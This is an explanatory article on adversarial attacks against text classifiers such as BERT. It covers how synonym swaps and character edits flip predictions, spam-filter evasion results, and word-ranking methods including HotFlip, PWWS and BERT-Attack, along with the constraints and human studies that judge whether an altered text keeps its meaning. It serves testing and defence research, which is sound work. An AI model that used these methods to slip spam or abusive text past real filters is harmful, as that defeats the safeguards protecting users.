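# Finding the word and character changes that flip a text classifier's prediction

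## What it means for a small change to flip a prediction

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a film review as positive or negative, an e-mail as spam or legitimate, or a news item by topic. Many classifiers that score well on ordinary text are sensitive to edits that would not change a human reader's judgement. Replacing a word with a synonym or misspelling it can change the predicted class. Researchers call the altered text an adversarial example. An attack is an automatic procedure that searches for one, whether the person running it wants to get spam past a filter or to test the filter before release. The classifier being tested is the target classifier, and the edit is a perturbation. A flip is a perturbation that changes the predicted class while the correct class stays the same.

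### From words to a decision

A classifier splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into numbers. It uses these numbers to compute one score per class. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to one. With two classes, this reduces to the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the difference between the two scores. A decision rule then picks a class, usually the most probable one. With two classes, that means a threshold of 0.5, though an operator can change it. People who run spam filters often set a higher threshold for spam because losing a real message is worse than reading a junk one.

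Much of the research on flips uses BERT, a neural network that Google released in 2018, as the target classifier. Google trained BERT on a large body of general text, and users adapt it to a classification task with labelled examples. The research often uses three datasets. SST-2 consists of single sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. IMDB consists of 50,000 full-length film reviews with the same two labels. AG News consists of short news items labelled as world, sports, business, or science and technology.

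An invented classifier, small enough to check by hand, shows the mechanics. It gives every word a fixed weight, adds the weights up, and takes the sigmoid of the sum as the probability that a review is positive. In "the plot is thin but charming", thin has weight −0.8, but has −0.1, charming has +1.5, and the other words have 0. The sum is 0.6 and the probability 0.646, so the prediction is positive. Suppose an attack may replace thin with slight (−1.0) or slim (−0.5), and charming with pleasant (+1.0) or delightful (+1.8). These replacements are the candidate sets of the two words. Together with the original words they allow nine versions of the sentence, with these probabilities:

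| | charming | pleasant | delightful |
|---|---|---|---|
| thin | 0.646 | 0.525 | 0.711 |
| slight | 0.599 | 0.475 | 0.668 |
| slim | 0.711 | 0.599 | 0.769 |

Only "the plot is slight but pleasant" falls below 0.5. The sum has to drop by more than 0.6 to flip the prediction, and "slight" lowers it by 0.2 and "pleasant" by 0.5, so neither swap is enough alone. The result also depends on the threshold. If it were 0.6 instead of 0.5, "slight" would flip the prediction by itself. In BERT, a word's effect depends on the words around it, so the effects of separate swaps do not simply add up as they do here.

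### Origins

The spam filters of the early 2000s worked much like this toy. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) studied a naive Bayes filter, which adds up a log-odds value for each word (how much more common the word is in spam than in legitimate mail, on a logarithmic scale) and compares the total with a threshold. For each spam message, the researchers computed the smallest set of edits that would carry the total across the threshold, allowing at most 20 edits. They tested three penalties for blocking a legitimate message. With the lowest penalty, which makes the filter most likely to call a message spam, it missed 94 of 481 unaltered spam messages. It missed 408 after synonym swaps drawn from WordNet, a lexical database, and all 481 when the spammer could add words instead. A second filter, designed to account for such edits, missed 164 after synonym swaps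 and 93 after added words. Both sides had a lot of information, since the simulated spammer had access to every parameter of the original filter and the second filter was built using the spammer's strategy.

In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, from the same year, Wittel and Wu tested an attack that required little more than a list of common English words. They generated 1,000 variants of one short spam message by adding 100 random words from the list each time. The SpamBayes filter accepted 943 of them as legitimate and marked the other 57 as unsure, while the CRM114 filter accepted none.

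A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the wider idea back to work by Kearns and Li in 1988. It dates the turn to gradient methods to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues independently used them to find adversarial examples. A gradient measures how the model's output responds to a slight change in each part of the input. For image classifiers, the resulting change to the pixels can be too faint for a person to notice. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time, and attacked one that sorted film reviews by sentiment. Text posed a new difficulty because an attack has to switch from one whole word or character to another, whereas a pixel can be made just slightly brighter.

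### A formal definition

Write f(x) for the class that the target classifier predicts for a text x, and c(x) for the correct class, which in practice means the class that careful human readers would choose. Write S(x) for the allowed set: all the texts that the attack may produce from x. A text x' is then a flip of x if it meets three conditions:

- x' belongs to S(x);
- f(x') ≠ f(x);
- c(x') = c(x).

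*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) defines S(x) exactly for word replacements. The text is a list of n words, each word has up to k − 1 replacements, and the attack may change at most m words. A list of n numbers describes each altered text, with 0 for an unchanged word and i for a word swapped for its i-th replacement. In the toy sentence, [0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1] stands for "the plot is slight but pleasant". Even a 20-word sentence with ten replacements per word and at most three changes has 1,159,201 versions, counting the original.

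Many authors use a looser test that requires only f(x') ≠ y, where y is the correct class of the original text. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts existing definitions by what they compare f(x') with. The "prediction change" definition compares it with f(x). "Corrupted instance", the paper's name for the looser test, compares it with c(x), which equals y. "Error region" compares it with c(x'), the correct class of the altered text. The toy classifier can show where these definitions give different results, if every word without a listed weight counts as 0.

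| Change | Correct class | Prediction | f(x') ≠ f(x) | f(x') ≠ c(x) | f(x') ≠ c(x') | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "thin but charming" becomes "slight but pleasant" | stays positive | positive to negative | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "slight but pleasant" stays as it is | stays positive | stays negative | no | yes | yes | no |
| "slight but pleasant" becomes "thin but pleasant" | stays positive | negative to positive | yes | no | no | yes, a correction |
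| "thin but charming" becomes "thin" | positive to negative | positive to negative | yes | yes | no | no |
| "thin but charming" becomes "thin not charming" | positive to negative | stays positive | no | no | yes | no |

The second row shows the main objection to the looser test, f(x') ≠ y. If a reviewer writes "the plot is slight but pleasant", the classifier is wrong before any edit, yet the looser test counts this as a successful attack. In the fourth row, the edit removed the praise and the classifier correctly changed its prediction, but the looser test counts the new prediction as a classifier failure.

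The third row shows that a changed prediction can also correct an error. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) notes that if two neighbouring texts receive different predictions, either could count as the adversarial version of the other. The usual remedy is to start only from texts that the classifier gets right. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) includes this condition in its definition, which requires x and x' to be close and share a true class, with a correct prediction on x and a wrong one on x'. Diochnos and colleagues point out that all three comparisons in the table agree under those conditions.

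Flipping a prediction can take many more changes than reaching an actual error. Diochnos and colleagues calculated both for a simple case in which the inputs are random strings of bits and a perturbation reverses some of the bits. The correct label is yes when every bit on a certain list is 1, and the classifier applies the same kind of rule with its own list. If the classifier's list has a bits and the true list has b, changing the prediction takes a/2 + 2^(−a) reversals on average. Reaching an error takes at most 1 + min(a, b) on average, provided the lists differ. With a = 40 and b = 4, changing the prediction takes about 20 reversals on average, while reaching an error takes at most five. If the lists are identical, no error is possible, but changing the prediction still takes about a/2 reversals on average.

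For text, the weak point is the condition c(x') = c(x). *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that the error region is typically not measurable, because nobody has labels for the perturbed inputs. Text attacks therefore rely on constraints, which are automatic rules that reject edits that appear to alter the meaning too much. If the rules miss such an edit, the reported flip may not be a real error.

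### Three tasks under one name

"Identifying perturbations" can mean finding a change that flips a classifier's prediction, predicting whether a given change will flip it, or detecting a text that someone has already altered. These tasks start from different information, and researchers check the answers against different things.

| Task | Starting point | Answer | Checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
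| Finding | a text and access to the target classifier | an altered text that flips the prediction | the classifier's output |
| Predicting | a text and a proposed change | whether the change would flip the prediction | the flip label |
| Detecting | one text of unknown history | whether an attack has altered it | the attack label |

An attack finds changes that flip a classifier's prediction by trying them and reading the results. A 20-word sentence can have more than a million versions, so trying them all is seldom practical. A predictor instead learns from changes whose effects have already been measured, and estimates the effects of new ones without submitting each to the target classifier. Defenders try to detect whether a text has been changed, usually without the original to compare it with. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues,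 2022) lists "perturbation identification and correction" among the families of defence.

These tasks use three labels that are easy to confuse. The class label is the text's correct class, the flip label records whether a given change flips the prediction, and the attack label records whether an attack altered the text. For "the plot is slight but pleasant", the class label is positive, and the flip label for the double swap that produced it is yes. The attack label is yes if an attack produced the sentence and no if a reviewer wrote it. A detector given only the sentence cannot tell these two cases apart.

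An altered text may also be called an adversarial example without flipping the prediction. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term, defines it as an input that an attacker intends the model to get wrong, whether or not the model does, though he notes that the field has no standard definition. Under his definition, "the plot is slight but charming" could be an adversarial example even though it doesn't flip the prediction, since an attack might well try it.

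### What the attacker can see

Attacks differ in how much of the target classifier the attacker can inspect. NIST distinguishes white-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, which assume little or no knowledge beyond the ability to submit inputs and read the outputs. A range of gray-box attacks falls between them. Research on text usually divides black-box attacks by what the attacker receives for each query, or submitted text. Score access provides the class probabilities, while hard-label access provides only the predicted class.

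In the toy example, a white-box attacker can see from the weights that slight and pleasant together are enough to flip the prediction. An attacker with score access can recover the same information from the probabilities. The logarithm of p/(1 − p) equals the sum, so the fall from 0.646 to 0.599 after swapping in slight means the sum fell by 0.2. Five queries, one for the original and one for each of the four single swaps, show how much each swap changes the sum, and a sixth confirms the flip. Under hard-label access, the first five queries all return "positive", so the attacker can't tell which swap came closest to flipping the prediction.

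NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have. It values white-box attacks mainly as a test against the worst case. An attacker without access to the target model's internals can also find changes that flip a different model's prediction, then try them on the target in the hope that they work there too.

### Attack success rate

The standard measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of correctly classified texts for which it finds a flip. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, from the documentation of the open-source attack library TextAttack, gives an example in which DeepWordBug, an attack that edits characters, targets a recurrent network trained on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews. The network misclassified 43 of 200 reviews before any attack, which left 157 to attack. DeepWordBug flipped 128 of those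 and failed on 29, so its attack success rate was 128/157, or 81.5%. Accuracy under attack, the share of all texts that the network still classifies correctly when attacked, was 29/200, or 14.5%, down from 78.5% before the attack. On average, the attack changed 15.5% of the words, about three in a 19-word review, and used 32.7 queries per flip.

The looser test f(x') ≠ y, applied to all 200 reviews, would give 171 successes, or 85.5%, because it also counts the 43 reviews that the network misclassified before any change. The gap between the two tests' success rates widens as the classifier becomes less accurate.

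An attack can fail on a text that does have a flip. DeepWordBug may have missed a flip in any of the 29 reviews whose predictions it failed to change, and only a certificate, a proof that covers every text in S(x), would rule that out. The success rate also depends on how large S(x) is. On the toy sentence, it is 0% for an attack that may change one word and 100% for an attack that may change two and searches thoroughly.

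## Scoring words by their influence on the prediction

An attack that cannot try every version of a text has to decide which words to change first. Most attacks use an importance score, a number that estimates how much the prediction depends on one word, and work down the list from the highest score. Write p(x) for the probability that the target classifier, given a text x, assigns to the class it predicted for the original text. Write J(x) = −log p(x) for the loss, which rises as p(x) falls. Each word wᵢ has a candidate set Cᵢ and an embedding eᵢ, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network. For a text of n words, the main scores are these:

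| Score of wᵢ | Formula | Access | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop on deletion | p(x) − p(x without wᵢ) | score | n + 1 queries |
| Drop on masking | p(x) − p(x with a neutral token in place of wᵢ) | score | n + 1 queries |
| Gradient size | ‖∂J/∂eᵢ‖ | white-box | one forward and one backward pass |
| Largest drop over replacements | max over w′ in Cᵢ of p(x) − p(x with w′ in place of wᵢ) | score | one query per candidate, plus one |

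### Removing a word

TextFooler, a word-replacement attack from 2020, ranks words by deletion. *BufferSearch* (2023) writes out its rule for two cases. If the predicted class stays the same after the deletion, the score is the drop in p. If the class changes, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new class's probability, so that words whose removal flips the prediction move up the list. (*BufferSearch* prints this extra term with its sign reversed. With two classes the terms would then cancel, and the most influential words would score zero.)

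Masking replaces a word with a neutral token, which removes the word's content but keeps its place in the sentence. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, lists three such tokens: an "unknown word" token, a vector of zeros and BERT's mask token. BERT-Attack uses the mask token, according to *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021). The survey also describes two scores suited to networks that process text from left to right. One measures how the output changes when the word is added to the text before it, and the other measures how the output changes when the word is added to the text after it.

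In the toy classifier, deleting a word and masking it have the same effect, because both remove its weight from the sum. The scores for "the plot is thin but charming" are:

| Word removed | Sum | Probability of positive | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| charming | −0.9 | 0.289 | 0.36 |
| the, plot or is | 0.6 | 0.646 | 0 |
| but | 0.7 | 0.668 | −0.02 |
| thin | 1.4 | 0.802 | −0.16 |

Deletion ranks "thin" last, even though the only flip in the candidate sets requires replacing it. "Thin" counts against a positive prediction, so deleting it makes the classifier more confident. Replacing it with "slight", which counts against the prediction even more, lowers the probability to 0.599. A deletion score measures the effect of removing a word, but the attack depends on the effect of swapping it for one of the available replacements.

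The effect of the bad rank depends on the rest of the attack. An attack that works through the whole list will still reach "thin" and find the flip, after wasting queries on any candidate replacements for the words ranked above it. But if the attack stops early or skips words with negative scores, it will swap "charming" for "pleasant", reach 0.525 and fail.

Deleting a word can also distort the score because the remaining text is unlike the texts the classifier learned from. "The plot is thin but" breaks off mid-sentence, so some of the change in probability may come from the broken sentence rather than the loss of "charming". Replacing the word with the mask token partly solves this for BERT, whose general training included masked words. Its training on classifying reviews normally would not have included them, so a masked review is still an unusual input.

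### Gradient size

A gradient score uses the gradient of the loss with respect to a word's embedding and needs no altered texts. It combines the derivatives for the embedding's components into one length. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018) adds up the absolute values of the derivatives. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), which ranks words in order to detect altered texts, takes the square root of the sum of their squares for each fragment of a word, then adds the results.

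Ranking words by gradient is faster than ranking them by deletion, because one backward pass gives the gradients for all the words, while deletion takes a separate query for each. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) found that TextFooler ran about twice as fast with gradient ranking. The 2021 survey cites a comparison by Yoo and colleagues (2020) in which the ranking methods performed similarly and the gradient method required the least computation.

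Gradient size can also fail to rank words. Suppose each word's embedding in the toy classifier is a single number, its weight. Changing any of the six weights by a given amount changes the sum by the same amount, so all six words have a gradient of size 0.354 and the score cannot rank them. A real network responds more strongly to some words than to others, but gradient size still doesn't show whether any candidate replacement lies in the direction that raises the loss.

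### HotFlip's estimate for every substitution

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) uses the gradient's direction as well as its size. It is a white-box attack that edits characters, and the "flip" in its name means replacing one character with another, whether or not the prediction changes.

With an alphabet of V symbols, the network receives each character as a one-hot vector, a list of V numbers in which the symbol's own entry is 1 and all the others are 0. Replacing symbol a with symbol b at position j changes a's entry there from 1 to 0 and b's from 0 to 1. Let v be the vector with −1 in a's entry at position j, +1 in b's entry at that position, and 0 everywhere else. The altered text is then x + v, where x is the original text.

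For a small step, the change in a function is roughly its gradient multiplied by the step. Applied to the loss, this gives

J(x + v) − J(x) ≈ ∇J(x) · v = ∂J/∂xⱼ⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂xⱼ⁽ᵃ⁾

where xⱼ⁽ᵇ⁾ is the entry for symbol b at position j. The best substitution, by this estimate, is the one with the largest difference.

One backward pass is enough to rank every substitution because it produces a derivative for every entry in the one-hot vectors, including those that are currently 0. Ebrahimi's doctoral thesis, *Robustness of Neural Networks for Discrete Input* (2018), explains that the network looks up an embedding by multiplying the one-hot vector by a table of embeddings. By the chain rule, the derivative for an absent symbol is therefore the dot product of that symbol's embedding and the gradient at that position. The thesis's speed test used sentences averaging 44 characters and an alphabet of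 80 symbols. A sentence of that length allows 44 × 79 = 3,476 substitutions, which an attack without gradients would have to submit one by one.

The same formula works for words, with the vocabulary in place of the alphabet. In the toy classifier, the derivative for any word is −0.354 times its weight, which gives these estimates:

| Replacement | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|
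| charming → pleasant | +0.177 | +0.207 |
| thin → slight | +0.071 | +0.076 |
| thin → slim | −0.106 | −0.096 |
| charming → delightful | −0.106 | −0.096 |

The estimate picks out both of the replacements that the flip needs, including the one for "thin".

Insertions and deletions are chains of substitutions. Turning "plot" into "pxlot" replaces l with x, o with l, t with o, and the blank after the word with t. The estimate is the sum of the four differences. A deletion similarly shifts the later characters left. Since longer chains have longer vectors, Ebrahimi and colleagues divide the estimate by √(2N), where N is the number of substitutions. The thesis reports that this correction had little effect.

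To make several changes, HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps the b most promising altered texts at each step and extends each by one more change. It recomputes the gradient after every change and scores a sequence by adding up the estimates for its changes, each made on the text as it stood just before that change. For r changes, this takes on the order of b × r forward passes and as many backward passes. Measuring the true loss of every option would multiply the number of queries by the text's length and the size of the alphabet.

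### How well the estimate worked

Ebrahimi's 2018 tests used a recurrent network that read AG News items character by character. HotFlip could change up to 10% of the characters, and no edit could produce a word already in the vocabulary. With a beam width of ten, it flipped more than 90% of the items even when the classifier had to give the wrong class a probability of at least 0.9. At a threshold of 0.5, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average, while the same number of random changes succeeded only 2.7% of the time. In one item, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the prediction from world news at 57% to science and technology at 95%.

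The changes affected human readers much less than the network. In a test with 600 news items, half of them altered, the median accuracy of crowd workers was 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the altered ones. The network is vulnerable partly because it builds a representation for any string of characters, including misspellings. After "local" became "loral", the nearest words in its representation were "moral", "Moral" and "coral".

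Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested word replacement, on a sentiment classifier trained on film-review sentences. They required each replacement to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech as the original word, and they ruled out changes to common function words. With one or two replacements, they could flip the prediction for only 41 sentences, 2% of those the classifier had got right. Some of the flips were odd. For example, replacing "good" with "terrific" in a scathing review turned the prediction positive. Because the constraints were so strict, the low count is weak evidence of the ranking's quality.

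The main theoretical objection to HotFlip is that a gradient describes small steps, while a substitution changes an entry from 1 to 0. In the toy classifier, the estimate becomes less accurate as the change in the sum gets larger. Replacing "charming" with a word of weight −1.5 would give an estimated rise in loss of 1.06, but the true rise would be 2.05. The ranking of substitutions would still be correct because the toy's loss always rises as the sum falls, but this is not guaranteed for a neural network.

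Ebrahimi tested the gradient estimate in two ways. On a German-to-English translation model, he applied the best estimated substitution to every word of each sentence and compared the estimated rise in loss with the true one. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. On a classifier, he compared gradient-based beam search with a search that used the true loss. Both flipped the prediction for every text in the sample, but the true-loss search needed only one character change for 59% of the texts, compared with 34% for the gradient search. The gradient search therefore missed an existing one-character flip in at least a quarter of the texts. It ran about 90 times faster, even though it used a beam of ten and the true-loss search used a beam of five.

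HotFlip uses the estimate only to choose which changes to try, then runs the classifier on the altered text to check whether the prediction has changed. A poor estimate can therefore lead to extra edits or a missed flip, but not to a false one. This makes the method better suited to a tester who needs many altered texts quickly than to one looking for the smallest possible change.

### Scoring the replacements themselves

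An attack with score access can measure the effect of each replacement directly. In *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2022) score a word by the largest drop in probability that any of its candidate replacements causes. They present this as a way to approximate the gradient over the available replacements. The missing-word objection doesn't apply to this method, because the attack could submit any of the texts it scores. In the toy sentence, "charming" scores 0.12 with the replacement "pleasant", and "thin" scores 0.05 with "slight". Replacing the two words in that order flips the prediction.

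This scoring takes one query per candidate, and Zhao and colleagues allow up to 50 candidates per word. The score is also exact only for a single change. Their attack uses the original text to pick the best candidate for each word and keeps that choice as other words change, but in BERT an earlier swap may alter the effect of a later one.

Against BERT on IMDB, their method flipped 99.6% of the correctly classified reviews and changed 2.3% of the words, while TextFooler flipped 99.1% and changed 8.7%. On SST-2, their method changed fewer words than TextFooler (10.1% versus 17.2%) but had a slightly lower success rate (93.5% versus 94.5%). These differences can't be attributed to the new score alone, because the method also has a second stage that restores original words one at a time and searches again for a flip with those that remain, and the two attacks use different candidate sets.

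An earlier attack combined both kinds of score. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, introduced PWWS, which works as follows:

1. For each word, compute the saliency Sᵢ, the drop in p when the "unknown" token takes the word's place.
2. Find the synonym that lowers p the most, and record the drop as ΔPᵢ.
3. Turn the saliencies into positive weights with the softmax function.
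4. Multiply each word's weight by its ΔPᵢ, and replace words in descending order of the product until the prediction changes.

The softmax matters for words with negative saliency, such as "thin" (−0.16). Multiplying by the saliency directly would give "thin" a negative score even though it has a useful synonym. The softmax instead gives it a weight of 0.137, compared with 0.228 for "charming". The final scores are 0.006 for "thin" and 0.028 for "charming", and PWWS flips the prediction with two replacements.

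The formula also limits how much saliency can affect the ranking. Two words' saliencies can differ by at most 1, since both are measured from the same p(x), so one weight can never be more than e, or about 2.72, times another. The ratio between two words' gains from their best synonyms has no such limit. When removing any single word barely changes the prediction, as often happens in a long review, the weights are nearly equal and PWWS ranks words almost entirely by ΔPᵢ, which Zhao and colleagues later used alone.

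### Are the important words the ones to change?

A comparison of four attacks by Ren and colleagues bears directly on this question. Three of the attacks chose the best synonym for each word by the same rule and differed only in the order in which they replaced words. One went through the text from beginning to end, another went by saliency, and the third was PWWS. The fourth attack picked synonyms at random. The attacks targeted convolutional networks (CNNs), which look at short runs of words or characters, and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. Yahoo! Answers is a set of questions and answers in ten topics. The table gives each classifier's accuracy under attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

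| Dataset and classifier | Random synonyms | Reading order | Saliency order | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, word CNN | 45.36% | 10.00% | 9.64% | 5.50% |
| IMDB, two-way LSTM | 37.79% | 3.57% | 3.93% | 2.00% |
| AG News, character CNN | 67.80% | 58.50% | 62.45% | 56.30% |
| AG News, word CNN | 74.13% | 60.70% | 59.70% | 56.72% |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 74.50% | 62.50% | 62.50% | 53.00% |
| Yahoo! Answers, word CNN | 82.09% | 69.15% | 66.67% | 57.71% |

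Saliency order beat reading order in three of the six settings, tied in one and lost in two, so ranking words by saliency alone was little better than starting at the first word. PWWS, which also accounts for the effect of each replacement, did best in all six. In every setting, though, choosing the best synonyms instead of random ones lowered accuracy by more than using PWWS instead of reading order. These classifiers predate the wide use of BERT, and the comparison would be worth repeating on newer ones.

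*Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021), which argues that simple heuristics are enough for text attacks, includes an even cruder baseline that visits words in random order. The baseline also picks replacements at random, so comparing another method with it cannot show how much a good word ranking helps on its own.

More recent attacks score words with tools designed to explain a model's predictions. *Subtle Shifts, Significant Threats* (Moreno-Muñoz, Ureña-López and Martínez-Cámara, 2025) compared three of these tools, LIME, SHAP and Captum. LIME alters the text many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the words by averaging each word's contribution over different combinations of the others. Captum is a software library that offers several such methods. After each tool had picked the influential words, a small language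 model supplied synonyms that fitted the context. The targets were BERT and two related models, DistilRoBERTa and XLNet.

The researchers rated the attacks by the share of predictions changed, reduced according to how many words the attack altered. LIME averaged 0.111, Captum 0.090 and SHAP 0.068. Their formula never cuts the share by more than half, so even the LIME attacks changed between 11% and 22% of predictions on average. The set-up may partly explain LIME's lead. LIME selects whole words, whereas SHAP and Captum can select fragments, and in those cases the attack replaced only the fragment. Captum did not run on XLNet, the model most resistant to the LIME attacks.

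Explanation tools that measure a word's contribution by removing the word have the same weakness as deletion. In the toy sentence, "thin" lowers the positive probability no matter which other words are present, so LIME and SHAP would both give it a negative value and rank it last if the signs are kept.

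## Which changes count as small

Importance scores rank the changes an attack can make, but they don't measure whether a change keeps the text's correct class the same. That depends on where the candidate changes come from and how strict the constraints are.

### Where replacements come from

Character attacks swap, insert, delete or replace letters, or use look-alike characters, such as a zero for the letter O in "mor0ns". They rely on the reader to recognise the intended word, but some edits garble it or turn it into a different one. *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "dumb" becoming "dub". HotFlip guards against this kind of error by ruling out edits that produce a known word.

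WordNet groups words into sets of synonyms, and a word with several senses belongs to several sets. "Film" and "movie" share a set and can usually replace each other. But an attack that ignores a word's sense in the sentence can pick a synonym from the wrong set. "Plot" shares one set with "patch", as in a patch of land, so "the plot is thin" may become "the patch is thin".

HowNet, a Chinese and English knowledge base, describes words by sememes, which are basic units of meaning. Attacks that use it treat two words as interchangeable if their sememes match. This yields more candidate replacements than a list of synonyms, but they may not be synonyms. If HowNet described both "apple" and "pear" only as "fruit", an attack could swap one for the other.

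Word vectors place words that occur in similar contexts close together. Antonyms often share contexts, since a film can be good or bad, so ordinary vectors are a poor guide to synonyms. TextFooler and GeneticAttack, another word-replacement attack, therefore use counter-fitted vectors, which researchers have adjusted to move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. Even with these vectors, a nearby word can be a bad substitute. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) reports that TextFooler changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike", and a film from "hardly memorable" to "just memorable".

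None of these sources takes the rest of the sentence into account. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, instead take candidates from BERT, whose general training taught it to fill in missing words. BERT-Attack works as follows:

1. Rank the words by the drop on masking and keep only a set percentage from the top.
2. Run the whole sentence through a copy of BERT that has had only its general training, and take the K most probable words at each position.
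3. Discard common function words and, in sentiment tasks, use a dictionary to discard antonyms.
4. Try the remaining candidates at the highest-ranked word. If none changes the prediction, keep the one that lowers the correct class's score most and go on to the next word.

The second step leaves the original word visible, which steers BERT's suggestions towards similar words. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT would score "dog" just as highly. Leaving the words visible also lets BERT produce candidates for every position in a single pass. If BERT splits a rare word into t fragments, there are Kᵗ possible combinations, and the attack keeps those that BERT scores as most natural.

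On IMDB, BERT-Attack cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4% while changing 4.4% of the words. In one review, it changed "highly recommend" to "inordinately recommend". Li and colleagues acknowledge that some candidate replacements are antonyms or unrelated words. They asked three people to label a mix of original and altered texts. The majority answer matched the original label for 91% of the original IMDB reviews and 85% of the altered ones. On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, agreement fell from 90% to 70%. Li and colleagues attribute the larger fall to words that the two sentences share, because changing one of them makes the answer harder to judge. Even so, the original label remains in doubt for many of the altered pairs.

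### Rules for rejecting changes

Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, write the general constraint as a limit σ on the perceived difference between x and x'. Text has no single natural measure of that difference, so attacks combine several rules, each with its own blind spot:

| Constraint | What it measures | A change it can miss |
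|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into the other | "not" to "now" |
| Share of words changed | changed words divided by all words | "good" to "bad" in a long review |
| Part of speech | whether the replacement belongs to the same word class | "good" to "bad" |
| Word-vector similarity | cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), where u and v represent the two words | "hardly" to "just" |
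| Sentence-encoder similarity | the same formula, with vectors that represent whole passages | one reversed word in a long passage |
| Grammar check | errors in the altered text minus errors in the original | any fluent change of meaning |

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. TextFooler accepts a replacement with a cosine of at least 0.5, which allows an angle of up to 60 degrees. GeneticAttack's threshold is 0.75, or about 41 degrees. Some attacks limit the distance between the vectors instead, but Morris and colleagues show that the two rules are equivalent for vectors of length 1, because ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v).

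A constraint has to suit the kind of attack. Changing "film" to "movie" takes five character edits, the most possible for words of those lengths, so a tight limit on edit distance would reject a good synonym. A spelling check would reject most character attacks, even when every reader can recover the original word.

A change can preserve a text's meaning and still alter its correct class. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from early modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct class.

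### Three versions of one review

These rules can fail, as three examples in *Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, by Xie, Brophy and colleagues, show. Each example alters "the acting is amateurish", a negative sentence from SST-2, and changes the classifier's prediction to positive.

| Attack | Altered text | Edit distance | Words changed | Real word | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
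| Pruthi | the acting is amateirish | 1 | 25% | no | negative |
| DeepWordBug | the acting is aateurish | 1 | 25% | no | negative |
| IGA | the acting is enthusiastic | 9 | 25% | yes | positive |

The two misspellings are flips because the classifier gets the sentence wrong even though a reader can still see that the reviewer disliked the acting. "Enthusiastic" reverses the reviewer's opinion, so the classifier correctly calls the sentence positive, and the condition c(x') = c(x) fails. The change is still counted as a success for IGA, a word-replacement attack.

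The share of words changed is the same for all three, so it can't distinguish them. A check on spelling, grammar or part of speech would do worse, since it would reject the two real flips and accept "enthusiastic", a correctly spelled adjective in a grammatical sentence. Edit distance separates the valid changes from the invalid one here only because the valid changes happen to be typos.

Xie and colleagues gathered more than 1.5 million altered texts from twelve attacks and included every text that changed the target classifier's prediction. A detector trained on this collection therefore also learns from some invalid flips.

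### The 2020 re-evaluation

Morris and colleagues measured how often the changes made by published attacks violated the attacks' own constraints. They ran TextFooler against BERT on IMDB, Yelp business reviews and Rotten Tomatoes, and GeneticAttack against an LSTM on IMDB and Yelp. For each combination, they drew 100 successful results and collected ten judgements of each from crowd workers.

The wording of the question mattered because people tend to call two texts similar if they share most of their words, even when the meaning differs. Earlier studies had asked how similar the two texts were. Morris and colleagues instead asked whether the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average of 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. On average, only about five of the ten judges chose the most common answer,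 so the rating of any single text is much less certain than these averages.

LanguageTool, an open-source proofreading program, found more errors after the attack than before in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Many were errors that people seldom make, such as "a grates, lanky flick". In a separate test on Rotten Tomatoes, judges labeled each text as real or computer-altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 57% of the altered texts and mistook 18.6% of the originals for altered ones.

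The researchers then used human judgements to set stricter thresholds. They first asked people whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and used the answers to choose a minimum word-vector cosine of 0.9. They then generated texts with that minimum at five sentence-similarity thresholds between 0.95 and 0.99, and had people rate 100 from each. At 0.98, the raters agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. The 0.98 threshold is for the version of BERT that Morris and colleagues used as the sentence encoder, and wouldn't carry over to an encoder with a different scale. Finally, they rejected any change that LanguageTool flagged as introducing an error.

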